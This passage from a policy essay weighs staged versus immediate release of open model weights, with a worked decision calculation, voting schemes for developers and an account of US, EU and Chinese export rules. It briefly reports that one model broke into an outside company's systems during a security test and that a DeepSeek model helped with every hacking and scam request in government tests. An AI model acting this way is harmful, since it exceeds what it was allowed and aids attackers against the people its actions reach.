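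The claim about the model's ability has held up well since then. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94% as real flaws, though not all were serious. As of May, firms had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious and agreed with that rating for 62% of them.

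Anthropic has also made its secret findings partly checkable. For each one, it publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the full description (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the text. The dashboard listed 7,349 of these entries in November.

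However, even if the danger was real, the delay may not have reduced it. To judge whether Anthropic's delay helped, a sceptic should ask how many flaws its partners fixed in their own products before comparable models became public, and how many of those fixes customers had installed. Anthropic's figures are much more detailed for open-source projects than for the software of the companies that had the model longest.

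Z.AI has more to prove, because its stage was meant to improve the model. The most useful thing it could publish is a comparison of the model it announced on August 14 with the weights it released on August 28, using the same attacks on both. It could also describe the problems its vetted partners found and say which ones it left unfixed. An outsider could do part of this without Z.AI's help by comparing the released model's answers with any saved from the API in mid-August.

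A developer may delay a release for publicity, safety or both. The reason is easier to tell when a stage causes the developer a setback it had not planned for, such as a test result that makes it miss its own date. None of the three Chinese releases missed its date.

### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what would have happened if these developers had released everything at once. Mozilla's 271 fixes came from a capable model, and Mozilla would presumably have found the same flaws if everyone had received the model that day. Staging let Mozilla fix them before attackers had the same tool. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used before Mozilla fixed them. The benefit of staging GPT-2 is also hard to measure, because the lack of visible misuse could mean either that staging worked or that the model was harmless.

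Comparing releases does not help much either. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out a month apart with delays of similar length, but they differed in ability, price and licence. If attacks rose more after one of them, the delay would be among the least likely explanations.

Project Glasswing could have supplied better evidence, since about 50 organisations got the model in April and about 150 more in June. Somebody could compare how many serious flaws the two groups had fixed by the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and how often attackers broke into each group afterwards. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic picked some of the world's largest technology companies first, and they would probably have done better even without earlier access.

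Reporting equally serious flaws in random order would remove that problem. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet managed to report, so some maintainers had to wait anyway. If it randomized the order, it could later check whether maintainers who heard earlier had patched more of their flaws by the time a comparable open-weight model appeared, and whether attackers had exploited fewer of those flaws.

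## Fourth step: choosing a rule for release or delay

Testing and staging give a developer better evidence, but it is never complete, and the developer still has to decide. In the 1970s, economists worked out part of a rule for such decisions while studying land that could not be restored once it was built on.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity whose environmental damage is uncertain and irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris, and showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

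An example in OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, shows why. Suppose we leave a forest standing for now. Preserving it will be worth 320 in total if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information, and 60 if not. Clearing it later will be worth 140 in either case.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. Someone who decides today to preserve the forest forever expects 190, the average of 320 and 60. Someone who waits to find out will preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, and so expects 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn something before making it.

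Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], E[D]), where V is the value of preserving, D is the value of developing, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the average value we get if we choose after learning the outcome, and the second is what we get if we choose now, using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because we can always ignore what we learn. It doesn't depend on disliking risk, but it does require that waiting teaches us something and that we can postpone the decision.

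Quasi-option value varies a lot in size. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary value of the forest right. In a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in an Iowa lake, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year came to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. AI developers may be closer to the Costa Rican case, because they know so little about the benefits and harms of a release.

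### A calculation for one release

The same reasoning works for model weights. It needs six quantities, which can be in dollars, lives or anything else as long as the units match:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of publishing the weights, beyond what closed access already gives | 100 |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a dangerous model is published | 5,000 |
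| c | What users lose if the release comes late | 5 |
| s | Chance that the delay exposes the danger, if there is one | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that someone else releases an equal model if the developer withholds | 0 or 0.9 |

Releasing now has an expected value of B − pL. If the developer delays, one of three things happens:

1. The model is dangerous and the delay exposes it, with probability p·s. The developer withholds it. With probability r a rival releases an equal model, and the world gets B − L anyway. Otherwise it gets 0.
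2. The model is dangerous but the delay doesn't expose it, with probability p·(1−s). The developer releases it late, and the world gets B − c − L.
3. The model is safe, with probability 1 − p. The developer releases it late, and the world gets B − c.

Now compare each outcome with releasing at once. In the second and third, which together have probability 1 − p·s, the delay has achieved nothing and has cost c. In the first it has avoided the loss L and given up the benefit B, unless a rival stepped in, so the average gain is (1−r)·(L−B). Delay is therefore better than releasing now when

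p·s·(1−r)·(L−B) > (1−p·s)·c

If no rival will follow (r = 0), the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 4,900 = 49 and the right side is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the developer should wait. In this example, releasing now and never releasing both have an expected value of 0. Waiting is worth 44.05, all of which is quasi-option value.

If a rival will follow with probability 0.9, the left side falls to 4.9 and the developer should release, though the margin is too small to mean anything. The more useful result is that r has to be close to 0.9 before release is the better choice. At r = 0.8, the sides are 9.8 and 4.95, so the developer should wait. The argument that somebody else will probably release it is therefore weak when the possible loss is 50 times the benefit.

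If the delay can't expose anything (s = 0), the left side is zero and delay never beats releasing now, however severe the danger. A developer who would learn nothing by waiting should either release the model now or withhold it for good. But with r = 0, an s above about 5% is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

A test can prevent a dangerous release only if it finds the danger and the developer acts on the result. If a company will publish on the promised date whatever the testers find, its s is zero.

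### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality compares delay only with releasing now, so a developer must also check whether to withhold the model altogether. If p rises to 0.05 and r stays at 0, delay still beats releasing now, but a clean test only lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 2.6%. The expected loss is then 128, more than the benefit of 95 from a late release, so the developer should withhold the model even if it passes.

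Tests can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one in ten safe models as dangerous, the advantage of waiting in the first example would fall from 44 to about 35.

A bigger omission is that defenders outside the company can use the delay to prepare. Suppose the developer learns nothing (s = 0), but patches and other preparations reduce the loss from a dangerous model by a fraction d. Delay then reduces the expected loss by p·d·L, which is 100·d in the example. Delay is worthwhile if d is more than 5%, so the result for s = 0 holds only if these preparations reduce the loss by no more than that.

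The calculation also accounts for whether a rival will release its model but not when. Open-weight models usually arrive some months after the closed models they match. Withholding may therefore only delay harm, but the delay is useful if defences are improving.

Finally, r is a single number, but people's alternatives differ. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights, distill a closed model or use a foreign one, while a small defender often can't. If so, withholding delays the defender more than the attacker it was meant to delay.

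Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, on average after 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have one. Publishing the weights at that point would give new capability to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also give it to nearly all opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get it.

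These rates are illustrative, and Commey doesn't conclude that release is better. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, closed access rose to 32.3% and almost tied with safeguarded open weights. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the odds that a policy is right.

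### Six rules

Developers and their critics rarely put numbers on any of this. They use simpler rules, which differ most in what happens when the evidence is missing:

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Publish unless harm is shown | That the model does serious harm | Release |
| Release if the marginal risk is small | How much the model adds to existing tools | Depends on who has to prove it |
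| Withhold above a capability threshold | What the weights can do at worst | Withhold, if the developer must rule the ability out |
| Release once defenders have prepared | That protections are in place | Withhold |
| Choose the most open option the evidence supports | That the next stage is safe enough | Stay at the present stage |
| Sort models into green, yellow and red zones | How the danger compares with society's defences | No fixed answer |

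### Publish unless harm is shown

In an open letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits, and thinks the worry is reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic did not sign the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

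This rule works best when harms are small, visible and repairable, because developers can then learn from them before the next release. It would have spared researchers the nine-month wait for GPT-2. The rule assumes that L is not much larger than B, or that developers can foresee large losses from earlier small ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the second assumption in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He argues that governments are very reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly to them, so the first serious harm will bring restrictions without anyone using political capital on them now. Waiting for that harm seems acceptable for hacking, where the first disaster would cost billions of dollars but would not destroy the internet. For bioterrorism, Alexander argues that most attackers are incompetent and that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes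 them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would be small and would serve as the warning.

But restrictions adopted after the warning can't recall the weights that made the attack possible. Alexander also concedes that the warning may not come, because bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly. Suppose someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, and AI takes one year to go from helping slightly to helping enormously. The chance of no attempt in that year is about 82%.

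### Release if the marginal risk is small

This rule is easiest to justify when a model is no more dangerous than one people can already download. Thinking Machines Lab gave roughly this reason for releasing Inkling.

But small increases in risk add up, as the example of ten successive releases under the first step illustrates. Part of the problem is that the marginal risks companies count can total less than the risk they create together. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can point to the other's model and count its own marginal risk as close to zero, even though together they have made the world more dangerous.

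Developers can also bias the result by counting only the risk that a release adds but all of the model's benefits. If people can already download a model that is almost as good, the new one adds little risk but also little benefit, so a fair comparison measures both against the existing model.

One remedy is to limit the total improvement across releases. A regulator, or developers acting together, could pick a starting date and decide how much better open-weight models may become at a dangerous task before they reconsider further releases. If the limit were 50% above the starting level and each release improved on the last by 10%, four releases would fit and the fifth would not. The limit could rise as defences improved, since the improvements add up to greater danger only if defenders don't keep pace. However, developers might hurry to release before their competitors used up the allowance.

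Tse and colleagues propose a looser approach, which is to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. They don't say how large a cumulative increase should trigger a change.

### Withhold above a capability threshold

A threshold makes most sense for a catastrophe that nobody could repair. Suppose a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, and publishing it added a third of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. That would add 100,000 expected deaths a year. If we value each death avoided at $1 million to $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Very few models could bring benefits that large by being open instead of closed.

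The estimate depends on the figure of a third of a percentage point, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. That is still a great many deaths, but somebody might accept them for a large enough benefit.

Some of the people most worried about future AI systems escaping human control might accept even the higher toll, because a small reduction in the chance of a much larger disaster could outweigh the deaths. Open weights could bring that reduction, since they help outsiders do safety research and show the public what AI can do. This position is coherent, but it depends on two very uncertain estimates, and developers could provide much of the same benefit by giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models. Open weights may also help people build more capable systems sooner, which would make the larger disaster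 more likely.

The main weakness of a threshold is that it depends only on the model. Commey notes that the right decision can differ between two equally capable models if attackers have better alternatives to one of them, or if defenders can respond to it faster. A threshold without a review date would keep a model closed even after rivals had published better ones.

Tse and colleagues add that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a closed model, because a closed model's safeguards remove some of the risk. A company that uses the same threshold for both is therefore too strict with its closed models or too lax with its open ones.

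### Release once defenders have prepared

Under this rule, defenders use stronger closed models to prepare for weaker open-weight ones. A developer would publish the weights only after defenders had fixed the flaws the model can find, or blocked the other routes to harm. Alexander relies on this too, expecting aligned closed models to give about six months' warning of what open-weight models will be able to do.

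*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the patch. Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on the AI model it uses.

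When both sides get a better model at the same time, attackers still benefit from their shorter path. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up hardly better off. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.26. The best head start in that case was 24 weeks with two flaws, and typically 12 weeks with one. Anthropic gave the public access to a comparable model after nine weeks.

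These numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, judge the success rates from published benchmarks. The study also covers access to a model in general, with or without its weights. More importantly, it assumes that the attacker has to wait for the developer to release the model, which leaves out the possibility that someone steals it or that a rival publishes an equal one.

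Commey includes that possibility. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 per year), that is about 9% for a two-week head start, 42% for three months and 70% for a year. No head start would raise it above 72%, because some attackers would find a substitute first. If λ were 4 and μ were 0.5, a one-year head start would give 11%.

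Commey therefore recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered. That brings back the problem that slow defenders could block a release indefinitely. And if a danger has no practical defence, this rule amounts to a permanent ban.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. It would widen access in stages, moving to the next only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky to release today could become releasable once defences improve. Özcan and colleagues likewise want developers to base the decision on demonstrated safety and context rather than ideology or precedent.

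This is closest to the logic of quasi-option value. It suits a developer that can move from a few trusted testers to monitored public access, learns a lot at each stage and can still turn back. In the calculation, s is high and c is low for such a developer. Thinking Machines Lab also recognises that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

But the rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two reviewers could agree that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether the evidence "supports" publishing it. The final stage should also require much stronger evidence than the one before it, because only the final stage is irreversible.

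### Green, yellow and red zones

To sort models into the zones from the third step, Tse and colleagues compare the danger with society's ability to absorb it, which they treat as resilience. The danger depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after a skilled adversary has altered it. Resilience includes, for example, good software security and the screening of DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds society's resilience.

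The same weights could therefore be in the red zone today, the yellow zone after DNA companies improve their screening and the green zone some years later. A fixed capability threshold does not account for these changes.

Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" but give no formula for weighing the four factors, which weakens their rule. A developer that wants to release can be optimistic about resilience, the hardest factor to measure. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staging, but without the results of Z.AI's safety review, outsiders can't tell which zone the model belonged in.

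### When permanence is the benefit

Irreversibility also counts in favour of release, because nobody can switch off downloaded weights as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Alexander calls open weights the only way for users to truly own an AI rather than borrow it on a company's terms. The theory of irreversible choices supports users who want this permanence. A hospital that reorganises its records around a closed model spends money and effort it can't recover, and another party can then withdraw the model. That risk gives the hospital a reason to wait, just as possible danger gives the developer a reason to delay release. Having the weights on its own machines largely removes the hospital's reason.

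Governments want the same assurance. According to Commey, a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing mission systems on their own. Commey's calculations include the possible losses from depending on a provider that could be hacked, be politically captured or fail for everyone at once. Closed access was best in 25.8% of cases when those losses were in the lowest quarter of their assumed range, but in only 12.7% when they were in the highest quarter.

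Two things limit this argument. People can already keep the older open-weight models forever, so a new release makes only its improvement over them permanent. Some users can also get a permanent copy without the weights being published. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines, and a company could license its weights to a hospital on terms that forbid the company from withdrawing them. Any of these private copies could leak, as LLaMA did, but there would be far fewer copies than after publication.

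Private copies wouldn't help people whom no company would choose as recipients, such as a dissident, an amateur researcher or somebody in a country under sanctions. Only public weights give them access that a company or government can't easily take away. Public weights give criminals the same access, so permanence raises both B and L.

### The costs of caution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to always choosing the cautious option, which is one way a developer might respond to all this uncertainty. He argues that there are risks on all sides, so a rule of universal precaution would forbid every step, including doing nothing. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting too soon can waste unrecoverable money and acting too late can cause irreversible warming.

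Delaying a model can lead to deaths if, for example, clinics without reliable internet would have used it to diagnose patients. If the units in the first example are lives, a delay that leads to 5 deaths is worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of about 49 lives, but a delay that leads to 50 deaths is not. If a rival is 80% likely to release an equal model, a delay is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer than about 10 deaths. A developer therefore needs to estimate who will go without the model, and can't count only lost sales.

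The benefits lost to delay also depend on timing. The blog post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces benefits gradually but sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. For example, a model that could help defenders during a wave of attacks is worth much less to them if it is released afterwards.

Keeping models closed can also concentrate power. Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology in a few hands and creates single points of failure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. A two-week delay hardly affects the concentration of power. But if developers withheld every generation of frontier weights, customers and smaller companies could come to depend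 on a few providers, and nobody could easily undo that dependence. A developer that considers only the irreversibility of release would overlook this risk.

The companies making these estimates also have money at stake. Commey observes that a company that earns its revenue from closed access profits from withholding weights, whether or not that makes anyone safer. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard, or wants to undercut a competitor, may publish too readily because other people bear most of the harm. The first company has a reason to exaggerate L and the second has a reason to exaggerate c, so neither should make the estimates alone.

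## Fifth step: settling who has to agree

A company that profits from releasing or withholding weights should not judge the danger alone. But even developers with no money at stake would release dangerous models too often if each decided separately.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%. One release is enough for anyone to download the weights. If N developers each err independently with probability p, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

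*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several people can release something, it is released too often, even if they all care only about the common good. Developers' estimates of the value of releasing a model may be right on average, but the release depends on the most favourable estimate, which is usually too favourable. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publishing would.

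The 65% figure assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, since developers use many of the same public tests but retrain their models in different ways.

### Sharing evidence, voting and deferring

Developers can start by sharing their evidence, which helps if one of them has found a danger that the others missed. But a description of how to retrain a model for hacking may be too dangerous to share. People with the same evidence can also disagree, as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's H5N1 paper.

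A developer that cannot consult the others can discount its own judgement. It should ask how good the release would be if every other developer had decided against it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the discount for a simple case, in which the true value of a release varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and each developer's error is equally large. A developer on its own should release if its estimate is above 0. With two developers the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mostly affects those who fail to allow for it, though people often treat it as a flaw in any collective action. However, a developer has to know roughly how many others could release, and its restraint achieves nothing if one of them releases without making the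 same allowance.

Voting is more robust. Suppose the ten developers also misjudge a safe model as dangerous 10% of the time. The number of votes needed for a release then determines which mistake is more common:

| Votes needed to release | Chance that they release a dangerous model | Chance that they block a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 of 10 | Less than one in a million | 7% |
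| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore creates the opposite problem, because one person's mistake can block a release that should go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. If a mistaken release would do far more harm than a mistaken delay, requiring eight of ten votes may be better than requiring six, but requiring all ten is hard to justify. The table also assumes that voters make errors independently. If all ten trust the same bad test, they are no more reliable than one voter.

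Blocking a useful release can do harm. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that GLM-5.2 let Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in in hours instead of days. If a single cautious reviewer had vetoed GLM-5.2's release, Hugging Face would have had to use another open-weight model or investigate much more slowly.

Developers can also agree to follow an existing institution. In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines. Following an institution works if it has authority over everybody who could go ahead. National laws don't cover everybody, so if developers follow them, the curse applies to countries instead, and the country most optimistic about a release is the one most likely to allow it.

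One objection to all of these remedies is that much progress came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that restraint would not clearly have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. The objection is persuasive for a model like GPT-2, whose largest version two students replicated and published without evident harm. It is much weaker for a model that could help cause an epidemic, because a record of harmless releases does little to predict the first harmful one.

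### American law and the order of June 12

In most countries the developer alone decides whether to publish weights. The United States came closest to regulating weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. *The Open Weight Paradox* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ calculations in training and notes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵.

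The rule exempted all published weights, however capable the model. This was practical, because nobody can contain weights after publication, but it let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption would encourage countries facing restrictions to turn to open-source AI.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before it would have taken effect, and it no longer restricts anyone. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say the government rescinded it, while the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes a policy of not enforcing it.

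On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order, by letter, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only selected security partners had it.

Mayer Brown explains that the department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Using either to control remote access to an AI model was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The government could reply that a foreign lab can distill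 a model through remote access, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that existing export rules treat comparable cases more leniently. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued.

On June 26 the department allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

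Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the problem. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by law and based on technical facts.

### How open-weight developers used the shutdown

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as something no border could cut off. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

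*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three model announcements as responses to the order. Training a model takes too long for the order to have caused Z.AI or Rio de Janeiro to build theirs. It may have changed when they released them, and it certainly gave them a better sales argument.

No such letter could have switched off Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that had matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration.

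### A review that leaves out open weights

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to look for hacking risks before launch. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association. MacCarthy adds that other developers have little real choice about taking part, since a company that refuses may face export controls.

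If so, the government reviews the models it could still shut down after launch and skips the ones it couldn't. For example, Meta intends to publish the weights of the successor to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that broke into an outside company's systems during a security test. MacCarthy doesn't see wider access as a reason to test the successor less.

A worst-case test already allows for people stripping the safeguards from open weights, yet that possibility is the usual defence of the exclusion.

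No federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. Members of Congress have proposed a federal AI regulator, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. California's frontier-safety law, in force since January, requires companies to report incidents. If Congress does create a licence, the courts may have to decide whether weights are protected speech, as they did for source code in the 1990s. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.

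### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission to publish weights either. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest version of Llama 3.1 is above that threshold, although it was below the abandoned American one.

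Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must assess the risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, only a restriction before publication would achieve much.

### China's draft controls

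In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public. Companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and they have still regularly published powerful open weights.

The government may now want more control over those releases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models (CNAS, 2026). The options included barring public release. On October 16 the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models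 trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

The Chinese draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The draft controls transfers of the technology, whereas the American order controlled access to a model. Controlling transfers makes more sense if the aim is to prevent irreversible releases, because a provider can cut off access later.

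The open-source exemption matters less than it may seem. It protects weights that people have already downloaded, which China could not recall in any case. But if a developer needs even a simple licence to publish a new model's weights, officials will be able to refuse. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since October 16. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that the government is not stopping open releases but is making clear that it can. Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft is consistent with that conclusion.

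Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. As Cheung and Wang report, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposes three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source models, submit frontier models for a security assessment, and normally keep models that bear on national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. That ban would cover GLM-5.3, whose strongest skill is finding vulnerabilities.

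China also has strong reasons not to go that far. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country has about 5% of the computing power of the United States. Publishing weights lets developers worldwide improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers design hardware for them. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can also run the models offline, without relying on a foreign company that could cut them off.

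### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they depend on what developers elsewhere publish. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the Chinese draft as a possible turn away from open weights that would affect AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it uses. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports a count, by its author and two CNAS researchers, of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half rely on weights that somebody else chose to publish.

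These countries would keep the models they have already downloaded but might not get the next ones. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away in order to sell the technology around them, so even a free model can tie a country to its supplier.

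They also have reasons to want restraint. An attack using an open-weight model could harm a hospital in Nairobi, yet Kenya has no say in whether a company in Beijing or California publishes the model. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for voting in general. A vote among those able to act leaves out almost everyone who will live with the result, as well as anyone who decided the technology was too dangerous to develop.

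### Whether one country's veto can work

A national veto delays open access only until somebody abroad publishes an equal model. If an American review stops nine out of ten dangerous releases, but a foreign developer publishes an equal model half the time anyway, the review keeps the capability out of public hands in 45% of cases and at best delays its release in the rest.

The delay from a veto depends on which country is ahead. Closed American models lead open-weight ones by several months, so a veto on publishing their weights would delay public access to comparable models by about that long. A veto on Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling would have caused almost no delay, because people could already download GLM-5.2. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese veto would therefore currently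 limit what people can download more than an American one would. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that an American ban on domestic open releases would push the world towards Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. The argument is mainly about influence, but such a shift may also affect safety. According to a CNAS (2026) commentary, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in US government tests, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

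MacCarthy would go further and ban foreign models that fail an American review. The ban could cover hosting sites and cloud companies, but not those outside American jurisdiction, so MacCarthy also wants China's cooperation.

### What an agreement would need

The United States and China produce most of the models that matter here, so an agreement between them could do far more than either country's veto. It would need at least the following:

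- A narrow subject. China won't give up open weights in general while it is short of computing power, but it might agree not to publish models that pass a set level of skill at building exploits or helping with biological weapons. Moonshot has already shown the principle by cutting hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and still releasing a leading model.
- The same worst-case test for everyone, with a fixed starting date for comparisons.
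- Results before any developer promises a release date.
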